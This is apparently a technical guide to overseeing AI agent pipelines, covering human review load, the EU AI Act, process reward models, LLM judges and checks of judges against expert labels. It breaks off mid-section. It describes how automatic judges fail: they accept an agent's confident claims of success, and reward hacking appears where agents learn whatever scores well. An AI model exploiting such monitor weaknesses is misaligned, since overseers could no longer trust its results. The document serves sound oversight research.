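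The largest current example is remote assistance for driverless cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles giving more than 400,000 rides a week. By November the fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles, all of which were recalled (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

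Waymo has 70 people supporting some 57,000 rides a day, about as many people as the research assistant would need for 10,000 requests a day. Seventy people working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or at most 1.8 minutes per ride. If the cars average 15 miles an hour over their 4 million weekly miles, those hours equal about 4% of the driving time. The staff therefore cannot be approving every turn.

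Waymo described how its remote staff work in a letter to US senator Edward Markey, who had asked several companies about such staff. They answer requests from the software rather than watching the cars. When the software encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request to a pool of staff. One of them responds, then returns to the pool. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time to read the request. The software keeps driving in the meantime, can reject the advice, and resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone has answered. Waymo did not disclose the number of requests.

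Aurora wrote to the same senator that a truck must stay safe even if nobody responds to its request, for example by pulling off the freeway. At May Mobility, which also replied, remote staff can approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes, which is close to judging a step. But the vehicle proposes one only when it would go beyond its approved driving behaviour, and its software checks the staff's decision before acting on it. These are the companies' own accounts, written to reassure a legislator, but they describe the same arrangement. It works because requests are few, the vehicle can wait safely, and staff can answer each question in seconds.

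During a power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars sent more requests for human help than people could answer promptly. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the reply. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that these requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Replies slowed, and some cars stood still at intersections, adding to the congestion in already disorderly traffic. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later.

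Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo dealt with the surge mainly by reducing the need for human judgement. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests from its cars, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for less confirmation.

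The staffing estimate for the research assistant assumed that requests are independent, and a shared cause would break that assumption too. Suppose a big news event doubles the number of requests while 75 people are on duty. They can give 150 verdicts a minute, but the assistant now needs 278. After an hour they are about 7,700 verdicts behind, which would take 51 minutes to clear even if no new requests arrived. A change to the layout of a popular website could also create a backlog by making many steps harder to judge at once.

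### Human oversight in law

Laws that require human oversight generally call for human judgement less often than at every step. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, the problem seen with the permission prompts. The oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting.

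None of this requires a person to judge every step. A supervisor could meet much of it by watching summaries, investigating unusual runs and using a stop button, which is human-on-the-loop supervision. The article is stricter about certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This human-in-the-loop control covers only a single consequential decision.

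These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force postpone the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the new date covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 14. The obligations for other high-risk systems start in 2028.

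The listed high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and safety components in the supply of water. A tool that tells residents how much water the town used is unlikely to count as high-risk, but software that helps control the town's pumps might. If it did, the developer would need to give somebody the knowledge, time and power to intervene. Someone who clicks through 960 approvals in a shift has the power to intervene but little time to judge each step.

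### Which judgements can still go to a person

Asking a person about a step is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the step is wrong, *d* the chance that the person notices and the system can put it right, *L* the loss this would prevent, and *c* the cost of asking, including the user's wait. If one step in 20 is wrong, a person catches 80% of the errors and asking costs $0.10, the question is worth asking when a mistake would cost more than $2.50. If a tired person catches only 5%, as the testers did late in a session, the threshold rises to $40.

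The value of *L* depends on whether a later step can repair the mistake. The misreading at step 7 did little harm because step 11 replaced it. If the assistant emails a wrong figure to the town council, no later step can retrieve the message. Errors that are easy to undo are therefore poor candidates for human review, but an irreversible action deserves review even when the assistant is probably right. Anthropic similarly made the automatic check the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the systems that serve real users.

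Questions also have to be rare to keep *d* high and the queue short. Small teams need a larger share of idle time than large ones to keep waits short. Two people who are busy half the time can answer 2,880 questions a day, with an average wait of 10 seconds before one of them is free. Those questions cover 1.4% of the assistant's steps, or about two steps for every seven requests. The other 98.6% must either have an automatic judge or go unjudged.

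For the research assistant, a person might judge any step that sends a report to anyone other than the user, pays for access to a database, or publishes a claim about a named individual. The reading, searching and arithmetic that make up most of the 20 steps would stay automatic. The user should answer questions about their own wishes or private data. Other questions can go to the two people on duty, if users have agreed to that.

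The person also needs enough context to answer quickly. If the message says only "Approve step 18?", they have to read the trace. If it shows the 15%, the two figures behind it and the list of recipients, they can check it in a few seconds. Ban and colleagues tested the effect of context on the cases that their two debating LLMs could not settle. Crowdworkers who saw the arguments from both sides were right 92.0% of the time, with relevant and irrelevant passages weighted equally, compared with 87.3% for those who saw only the passage and the question's accepted answers. Arguments for both verdicts may also bias people less than a single suggested answer, though the experiment did not compare the two.

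Finally, the developer has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Aurora's trucks pull over. The assistant can similarly save the report as a draft, tell the user that it has not been sent, and move on to work that doesn't depend on it.

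## Building an automatic judge that works at run time

People will never review most of the research assistant's steps. Where a simple rule can't check a step, it needs a judge that answers in seconds and costs a fraction of a cent. People can set the judge's standard in advance by labelling steps, checking final results or writing guidelines. The judge then applies that standard to new steps while the user waits.

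### Training on people's step labels

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known process reward model. Labellers read solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative step. They saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one method.

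To qualify, labellers had to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers later mixed in more test questions and removed labellers whose quality slipped too far. They collected 1,085,590 labels and kept about 800,000, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The rest were quality checks or came from tasks that a labeller couldn't complete. The usable share, *u* in the budget formula, was therefore about 74%.

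The researchers then fine-tuned a language model to predict the label at the end of each step. A single pass through a solution gives a probability *p* that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product:

score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem, and the system submitted the one that the step-trained reward model scored highest. Choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 newer exam questions, with 100 solutions to each, the step-trained model's choices were right 72.9% of the time. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were right chose correctly 63.8% of the time, and submitting the most common answer was right 61.3% of the time.

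Current models solve far harder mathematics, but the same method works for a pipeline. The research assistant can write four versions of its next step, score them and carry out the best one. Each score takes one pass through a model that writes no explanation. The labels can also help train smaller judges. Lightman and colleagues used their large reward model, instead of people, to label the steps that trained much smaller ones. In those experiments, labelling attempts that looked convincing but ended in wrong answers was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling random ones.

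Multiplying step probabilities penalises long runs, which matters more for agents than for mathematics. A 20-step run with every step at 0.97 scores 0.54, while an 8-step run with every step at 0.93 scores 0.56 and ranks higher, even though each of its steps looks less reliable. Scoring each run by its lowest step would reverse the ranking. Lightman and colleagues tried both rules and found that the product worked better on their problems.

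Stopping at the first mistake also means the reward model never trains on steps that follow an error, so it has no examples of a recovery like the page reader's at step 11. It would correctly score the misreading at step 7 as low quality, but multiplying the step scores would then mark down the whole run even though the answer was correct.

### Step scores without step labels

A developer who knows only whether whole runs succeeded can still estimate how good each step was. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, introduces AgentPRM, which runs an agent many times on the same tasks and records how each run ends. The value of taking action *a* in situation *s* is the average

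*Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1/*n*) × Σ γ^*d* × outcome,

where the sum covers the *n* runs in which the agent took that action in that situation. The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *d* is the number of steps from the action to the end, and γ is a discount that makes quick successes worth slightly more.

Suppose ten runs of the research assistant accept 7.1 as the 2025 figure and two of them succeed, while ten others open the table again and nine succeed. Without a discount, accepting the figure has a value of 0.2 and reopening the table has a value of 0.9. A model learns to predict these values from the text, so it can also score situations that no run has reached. These scores are closer to importance judgements than human step labels are. A labeller marks a misreading as wrong whatever happens next, but the misreading's value stays high if the agent usually corrects it.

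Choudhury tested this in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A small agent with 3 billion parameters went through three rounds of training, each with 10,000 runs. After the first round, it completed 73.9% of unfamiliar tasks by itself and 84.3% when it wrote 16 versions of each action and took the highest-scoring one. After the third round, it completed 88.1% and 91.0%, respectively.

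The only human input is the test of whether a run succeeded, which in ALFWorld is the game's own rule. But the averages are useful only if several runs pass through the same situation, as they do in a game with fixed rooms and commands. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* that this is rare when agents work in open-ended language.

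Their method, iStar, gets around this by comparing how likely two models are to take the same action:

*r*(*s*, *a*) = β × log [*p*_new(*a* | *s*) / *p*_old(*a* | *s*)].

Here *p*_old is the action's probability under the agent before the latest round of training, *p*_new is its probability under a second model trained to favour successful runs, and β sets the scale. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of accepting 7.1 and a 20% chance of reopening the table, and the probabilities are 30% and 40% under the second model. With β = 1 and natural logarithms, accepting scores log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 and reopening scores log 2 ≈ +0.69.

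The second model learns from pairs of runs on the same task, one better and one worse. Training raises the value of

σ(sum of step scores in the better run − sum of step scores in the worse run),

where σ converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Step scores emerge from comparisons of whole runs because the probability of a run's actions is the product of their separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum over steps. A single pair says something only about the two totals. The model can tell which steps deserve credit only when similar steps keep appearing in better runs and not in worse ones, so a harmless habit of successful runs can earn credit too.

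In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent that trained on final results alone succeeded 77.4% of the time, and adding iStar's step scores raised this to 86.5%. The gain shows that the scores help training, but not that they match people's step labels.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows how to get similar scores without training a second model. Many language models have already been through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and get a reward for good results. The paper's score, the "progress advantage", is the log ratio between a model's probability for an action after this training and its reference model's probability. The idea rests on a standard result. If training maximises reward minus β times the model's divergence from the reference, the best possible model satisfies

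*p*_after(*a* | *s*) = *p*_before(*a* | *s*) × exp(*A*(*s*, *a*) / β),

where *A*, the advantage, is how much better the action is than the situation's overall value. Taking logarithms gives *A* = β × log(*p*_after / *p*_before).

On five benchmarks and four families of models, the progress advantage beat both scores based on a model's confidence and reward models trained for the purpose. The tests included finding the steps responsible for failures. But the formula is exact only for a model that training has made optimal, and it measures progress towards whatever the training rewarded. The developer also needs both models' probabilities, which are easy to get from open-weight models but often unavailable from commercial services.

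These scores measure importance only indirectly. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on assigning credit to steps, treats reward models, LLM judges and probability ratios as proxies until someone calibrates them against interventions or continued runs.

Zhang also proves that it may be impossible to tell from logs alone whether an action helps or harms. Suppose a website shows half its visitors a new layout, and the assistant's log doesn't record which layout it saw. The assistant uses the page reader on the new layout and search snippets on the old one, and every run succeeds. The page reader might work on both layouts and the snippets only on the old one, or the snippets might work on both and the page reader only on the new one. The log would be the same in either case, so a judge trained only on logs couldn't tell which component is better.

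### Giving an LLM the annotators' guidelines

The quickest judge to build is an LLM with a prompt that contains the annotators' guidelines, the step and its source. Sun and colleagues did this in their study of agents that operate a computer. Their annotators failed any answer, even a correct one, that the agent had not obtained or verified through the computer, and the LLM judges' prompt contained the same rule. People have to write the guidelines and label enough examples to check the judge, but they don't need to label a training set.

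Smaller dedicated judges are cheaper still. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, with the cheaper, faster models of three large vendors. The decision models were Jev, from the company TypeSafe, and the Decider, an open-weight model from Perplexity. In tests run in September and October 2026, every judge answered the same 5,003 questions about texts that people had already rated, including learners' essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies.

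| Judge | Approximate cost of 5,003 judgements | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.06 | 29 seconds |
| Decider | $0.06 | 2.5 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.80 | 14 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.20 | 105 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20 | 16 minutes |

Crowdworkers would have cost about $500 at $0.10 per judgment. The totals don't show how long a single answer took, because every judge handled several requests at once, but Little's law gives an estimate. Jev had 8 requests in progress and finished about 1,060 in 29 seconds, so each took roughly 0.2 seconds. Luna had 16 to 32 in progress for most of its work, so each took an estimated 3 to 5 seconds. Judging 20 steps one after another would therefore add about 4 seconds to a user's wait with Jev and one to two minutes with Luna.

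These figures come from short texts, so judging a step in a pipeline would cost more. Jev's bill works out to about 300 tokens (word fragments) per question. If each step of the research assistant required 10,000 tokens of context, judging 200,000 steps a day with Jev would cost $84 a day.

Despite their low price, the decision models were nearly as accurate as the LLM judges, and neither was significantly worse in more than 6 of 27 comparisons. More worryingly, all the judges often made the same mistakes. On the seven collections with graded scales, they agreed with one another more than with the human labels. When Jev was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their mistakes were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

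Shared mistakes limit what a developer can gain by combining judges. One design has Jev answer everything and sends its uncertain verdicts to an LLM. It matched the best LLM judge at less than half the cost on seven of the nine collections. But it beat the best single judge by at most 2.0 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold with hindsight. The errors that matter are those Jev makes with confidence, which are never sent to the LLM.

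Written guidelines may also leave out some of the criteria annotators applied. Human raters put 36.3% of their ratings of learners' essays in the top two levels of the scale, while Jev and the three LLM judges each put at most 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, though they call this explanation exploratory. The Decider was an exception, matching the human label 51.0% of the time, about as often as one rater matched the others (51.4%). A judge's prompt could include borderline cases that annotators settled by discussion, although the study didn't test this.

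### Reading the router's preferences

Some pipelines already contain numbers that look like importance judgements. A router chooses which model or tool handles each request, and an adaptive router adjusts its weights as results come in. BOHM, a method from *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (Armstrong, 2026), turns those weights into a score for every component, with no labels or extra model calls. If the router gives web sources a weight of 0.6 and, among these, gives one search service 0.7, that service scores 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The scores of the components at the ends of the paths add up to 1.

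BOHM describes what the router has come to prefer, and the router may be wrong. Armstrong is explicit that it does not measure a component's intrinsic importance. To show the difference, Armstrong had five models choose among five tools on seven benchmarks, then measured the tools' Shapley values by offering every possible subset of them. The rank correlation between BOHM and the Shapley values ranged from −0.80 to +1.00 across the 35 combinations of model and benchmark.

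On one set of coding problems, GLM-5.1 sent 69% of its requests to DeepSeek-V3.2, although gpt-oss-120b performed better. Qwen3-Coder had the third-highest Shapley value but received only 4% of the weight, while two tools with negative Shapley values received 15% each. A developer who deleted the one with the lowest weight would have removed a useful tool and kept two harmful ones.

BOHM also averages over many requests, so it can't show whether the page reader got this particular figure right. It is most useful for checking the router. If a component has a low weight but proves valuable when a developer tests it, the router needs attention.

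### How often judges find the faulty step

In 2025, the best method in the Who&When study identified the right step in 14.2% of failures. The study's logs recorded what each agent wrote but not the inputs it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, which includes those inputs for 220 failed runs from three systems, including Magentic-One and a coding agent. If a component whose job is to check others misses an error, the failure is attributed to that component.

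Their best judge for reading traces was an LLM agent that could search the trace and look up the fields it needed. A second version could also rerun the system to test its hypotheses.

| What the judge had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace and correct answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full trace, no correct answer | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| The same, plus reruns | 60.6% | 27.6% |
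| Agents' outputs and correct answer only | 54% | 17% |

The third row is closest to run-time conditions, but it still overstates run-time performance because the judge was given the whole run. For Magentic-One, judges found 52% of the faulty steps in the last third of a run and only 8% of those in the first third. Catching early mistakes matters most at run time, because there is still time to correct them. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones probably do better. The annotators' disagreements about which step was faulty also limit the scores.

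Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, built a judge called OAT that takes almost no compute to run. It learns what normal runs look like from about 100 successful ones, with no step labels. It represents each step as a list of numbers taken from a language model's internal activations, and a small network learns how those numbers usually change from step to step. A step far from the predicted path gets a high score. Yeh and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that about 20% of the steps in successful runs exceed it.

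The researchers marked the faulty steps by hand in 88 failed runs by an agent that used tools, then tested OAT on those runs. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of flagged steps that were faulty with the share of faulty steps that were flagged.

| Judge | F1 | Time per run |
|---|---|---|
| OAT | 0.435 | 7 milliseconds |
| GPT-4o | 0.212 | 4.2 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 0.181 | 40 seconds |
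| One random step | 0.255 | – |

The two LLMs did worse than picking a step at random. Two much older methods for spotting unusual data, applied to one step at a time, scored 0.411, so most of OAT's lead over the LLMs comes from learning what successful runs look like and flagging several steps, and only a little from following the path between steps. OAT scored 0.211 and the LLMs about 0.15 on Who&When, whose runs differ from those OAT learned from. The 7 milliseconds exclude reading the activations, which adds no time only if the developer runs the agent's model. Otherwise it takes about a second per run.

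OAT would need changes before it could judge steps live, because the method Yeh and colleagues describe places each step by its position in the finished run and draws a smooth curve through all the steps, including later ones. False alarms would be a bigger problem. Flagging 20% of normal steps means four false alarms in every healthy 20-step run of the research assistant, or up to 40,000 a day.

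Few of these alarms would be correct. Suppose 5% of steps are faulty and the judge flags 48% of those, as OAT did, along with 20% of the good ones. Then 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.19), or about 11%, of the flagged steps are faulty. If a retry repairs half of the faulty steps and spoils 5% of the good ones, Hegde's condition for retrying requires more than 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%, of flagged steps to be faulty. A rate of 11% is barely enough to justify rereading a web page and would not justify stopping the run.

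### Judging the whole run before it reaches the user

Judges do better when they only have to decide whether a run achieved what the user asked. The research assistant could run this check once, just before delivering the report. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models on their 1,019 human-labelled runs, and the best, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 89.7% of them correctly. On the 284 hardest runs, its accuracy was 69.7%. Rejecting every one of those runs would have scored about the same, because 70% of them were failures.

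In two thirds of the errors, a judge accepted an unfinished task as complete. The judges relied heavily on the agent's account of its work. Removing the agent's text changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge received changed only 5% to 7%. A confident closing claim is therefore often enough to get a failed run accepted. A majority vote of the three best judges gained only about one point, because they tended to be wrong about the same runs.

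Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100 for the full set, or 10 cents a run, so judging the research assistant's 10,000 daily requests would cost about $980. To cut this cost, Sun and colleagues trained two smaller judges, called OS-Shepherd, on nearly 100,000 verdicts that strong LLM judges had given almost unanimously. The larger one was right 85.6% of the time on the full set and 62.7% on the hard runs, and the pair cost 30 to 60 times less than the best judges. No person labelled the training runs, and the LLM judges that labelled them share a tendency to accept failures, so Sun and colleagues added a second stage of training aimed at failed runs that look successful.

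Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, studied a subtler failure, in which a run is competent but does the wrong task. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out both. Swapping the recordings within each pair produced the mismatched runs. In one, the user wanted a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then colouring and exporting it correctly. The benchmark has 523 matching runs and 850 mismatched ones, with a median of 121 steps. Reviewers spent 212.5 hours, or 15 minutes per run, confirming the mismatches.

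On the 528 hardest items, GPT-5.5 scored 80.9% when it could use tools to search the recording and 68.6% when it received everything at once, with matching and mismatched runs weighted equally. An open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, did better without tools (77.6% against 70.4%), so a developer should test both arrangements. Their errors also differed. GPT-5.5 with tools rejected 90.0% of mismatched runs but accepted only 71.8% of matching ones, while Qwen without tools accepted 93.8% of matching runs but rejected only 61.5% of mismatched ones.

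The judges identified unwanted side effects less often than any other kind of failure. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 approved a run that had posted a project update to a company-wide channel, which the user had not requested. When the researchers withheld the instruction, Qwen classed 98.9% of runs as successful, including mismatched ones. A judge in a pipeline therefore needs the user's request as well as the step. If the page reader returns the right figure for the wrong town, the step will look correct on its own.

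### Inherited bias and training against the judge

A reward model trained on ratings from annotators who favoured long paragraphs will also score long paragraphs higher, and will do so 200,000 times a day without the disagreement that several people might have shown. Giving an LLM the guidelines avoids the habits of particular annotators but introduces the LLM's own, such as accepting the agent's claims. Scores based on the result of the whole run avoid both problems when a program checks the result, but otherwise they inherit the biases of the person or model that judges it.

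Even if the judge is unbiased, choosing the version with the highest score also selects for the judge's mistakes. Suppose the assistant writes four versions of a step, and their true quality and the judge's random errors both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing with a perfect judge would improve quality by 1.03 on average over a random choice. Choosing with this judge would improve it by 0.73, but the gain measured by its scores would be 1.46. A consistent bias toward length does more damage, because the more versions the assistant writes, the more likely it is that one of them is very long.

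Training an agent on a judge's scores makes this worse, because the agent's behaviour shifts towards whatever scores well, which is called reward hacking. In one of Choudhury's experiments, the agent's success rate in ALFWorld peaked at 82% and fell to 70% as training continued, while its scores from the process reward model kept rising. Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge when this happened, but they all rose together, and only the game's own results showed the problem. An agent trained against a judge that accepts closing claims as true would probably learn to make more of them.

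In ALFWorld, Choudhury kept each new agent close to the previous one, so that it stayed near the situations the judge had learned from, and trained a new judge on fresh runs after each round of training. Both precautions helped. The game checks results automatically, so fresh runs need no human work. For the research assistant's planner and writer, each new judge would need another $37,700 round of expert labelling.

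## Checking the automatic judge with a small set of human labels

Checking an automatic judge takes far fewer human labels than training one, but the checks have to continue for as long as the judge is in use. A judge that misses a fault passes the faulty output, and its verdicts alone don't reveal the mistake.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate decided which of its test conversations had failed. In one batch of 100, the gate flagged none, while people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. In another batch, it caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found. The LLM judge inside the system wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned shopping carts or order confirmations. But its scoring form had only three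 categories, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The gate ignored those scores anyway, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. People found both mistakes only by reading conversations that had passed.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

For the research assistant, the check has five steps:

1. Draw 300 steps at random from the live traffic of users who have agreed to review, including steps that the judge cleared.
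2. Have experts label each step faulty or fine without seeing the judge's verdict.
3. Compare the experts' labels with the judge's verdicts.
4. Use the comparison to correct the judge's estimate of how often steps are faulty.
5. Repeat the check whenever a component, the judge or the judge's prompt changes.

The 300 steps should come from 300 different runs. Labelling all 20 steps in 15 runs would take less reading, but faults cluster within runs because one mistake by the planner can cause faults in many later steps. If the correlation between steps in the same run were 0.1, the standard formula for clustered samples would give an effective sample size of only 300 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 103 independent steps.

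At the pace assumed earlier, an expert needs about 66 seconds to judge a step and 48 to review what came before it. Three experts would spend about 28.5 hours on the sample and cost roughly $3,600, a tenth of the price of the full set of labelled runs.

The experts must label without seeing the judge's verdict, because seeing it biases their labels towards agreement. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tests whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, acknowledges as a flaw that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict.

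Suppose the comparison comes out like this:

| | Judge flags the step | Judge clears the step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say faulty | 55 | 14 | 69 |
| Experts say fine | 35 | 196 | 231 |
| Total | 90 | 210 | 300 |

The judge's sensitivity, the share of faulty steps it catches, is 55 / 69, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of good steps it clears, is 196 / 231, or 85%. It agrees with the experts on 84% of steps, but a program that cleared every step would agree on 77%. Rao and Callison-Burch ran this kind of baseline on chatbot replies that people had rated. Always giving the same rating matched the human label 60.0% of the time, more often than the decision model Jev or any of their three LLM judges did.

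### When the reference labels are wrong

Sensitivity and specificity treat the experts' labels as correct, so mistakes in the labels count against the judge. Suppose 15% of binary labels are wrong at random and a judge is right 95% of the time. The judge agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.815.

Suppose an automatic judge gives the correct yes-or-no verdict 95% of the time, and the human labels used to check it are wrong 15% of the time, independently of the judge's errors. The judge will match the labels only 81.5% of the time, and even a perfect judge would score only 85%. A true gap of ten points between two judges will show up as seven. A developer who knows the labels' error rate, *e*, can recover the judge's true accuracy as (0.815 − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*), which gives 0.95 here. If three annotators are each wrong 15% of the time and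 err independently, their majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time, and the judge's score rises to about 89.5%.

This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. If the two share a weakness, such as trusting confident prose, their shared mistakes count as agreement and raise the judge's score. Suppose a judge is right on only 85% of steps, the labels are again wrong on 15%, and two thirds of the judge's mistakes fall on steps that the annotators also mislabelled. Both are then right on 80% of steps and both wrong on 10%, so the judge scores 90%, well above the better judge's 81.5%.

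Reviewers cleaning up labels tend to recheck only the steps where the judge and the labels disagree, which makes this worse. In the last example, they would correct the labels on 5% of steps and confirm the judge's mistakes on another 5%. The judge would then score 95%, although it is right only 85% of the time, because nobody rechecked the mistakes it shared with the annotators. Reviewers should also recheck a random sample of the agreements, with the sources open.

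### When a judge may replace an annotator

Experts disagree with each other, so a judge that disagrees with some of them may still be as good as one of them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this idea into a statistical test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 random items. The researcher leaves out one annotator at a time and counts how often the judge matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the left-out annotator does, and how often the left-out annotator matches them at least as well as the judge does.

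The judge beats that annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin. The margin reflects the higher cost of human labels, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. They also correct for running several tests at once. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose three experts label 100 of the research assistant's steps, and expert A and the judge are each compared with the other two experts. A and the judge match them equally well on 80 steps, A does better on 12, and the judge does better on 8. The judge does at least as well as A on a 0.88 share of the steps, and A does at least as well as the judge on 0.92. The gap of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.045, so it is significantly smaller than the 0.2 margin used for experts, and the judge counts as beating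 A. The gap is not significantly smaller than 0.1, the margin for crowdworkers, so if A were a crowdworker, the same data would not justify replacing A with the judge. Because the choice of margin can decide the result, a developer should fix it before collecting labels.

Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs, all now old, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one LLM passed with at least one way of prompting. Results also varied within a dataset. When rating images of skin lesions, all the LLMs passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. The developer should therefore run the test separately for the page reader and the planner.

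The test requires the same people to label every item, which often isn't practical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's label and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The LLM passes if the results rule out a rise of more than 10% in disagreement. With a human alpha of 0.60, for example, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by at most 0.04.

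Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs, and 35.3% of the 201 pairings of a judge with a dataset passed. With the best prompting technique for each pairing, 47.3% did. The results depended most on the task. Every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set about loneliness, where people had agreed with each other almost perfectly (alpha 0.90). About 100 items were often enough for the test. The researchers could check the test itself on one image dataset with known answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

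A judge that passes is about as good as a typical member of this panel, but the panel may be wrong and another panel may disagree, as Narayanan showed with SummEval's experts and crowdworkers. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when the human alpha is below 0.2. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1.

### Correcting the fault rate

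Even a judge that passes will miscount. The research assistant's judge flags 30% of live steps, but the developer wants to know how many are really faulty. Rogan and Gladen published a formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and it works for judges too:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the judge's figures, this gives (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.65, or about 23%. Of every 100 steps, about 23 are faulty, and the judge catches 18 of them. It also wrongly flags 12 of the 77 good ones, for a total of 30 flags.

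The correction matters most when faults are rare, because false alarms then make up most of the flags. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an LLM judge to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. For that judge, the formula lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2% but leaves a raw rate of 20% almost unchanged.

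The formula fails when the sample contains too few examples of one kind. In the study of recommended items, the specificity for a film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The formula also fails for a judge that flags nothing, like the gate in the coffee agent. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, a flagged rate of zero gives a fault rate of −23%. An impossible rate means that the developer needs more labels or that the judge's error rates have changed.

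Even a plausible corrected rate can be imprecise. The estimate of sensitivity rests on only 69 faulty steps, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 70% to 90%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that carries this uncertainty through to the corrected rate. For the research assistant, with 20,000 judged steps, the standard error comes to 0.033. That is less precise than ignoring the judge and using the share of the 300 steps that the experts called faulty, which would have a standard error of √(0.23 × 0.77 / 300) ≈ 0.024.

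Under the condition Lee and colleagues derive, a judge that is equally accurate on faulty and good steps must be right at least 88% of the time at this fault rate to improve on human labels alone. They tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough. Even GPT-4.1-mini, a small and older model, was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

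### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, uses the human labels to measure the judge's average error and subtracts it:

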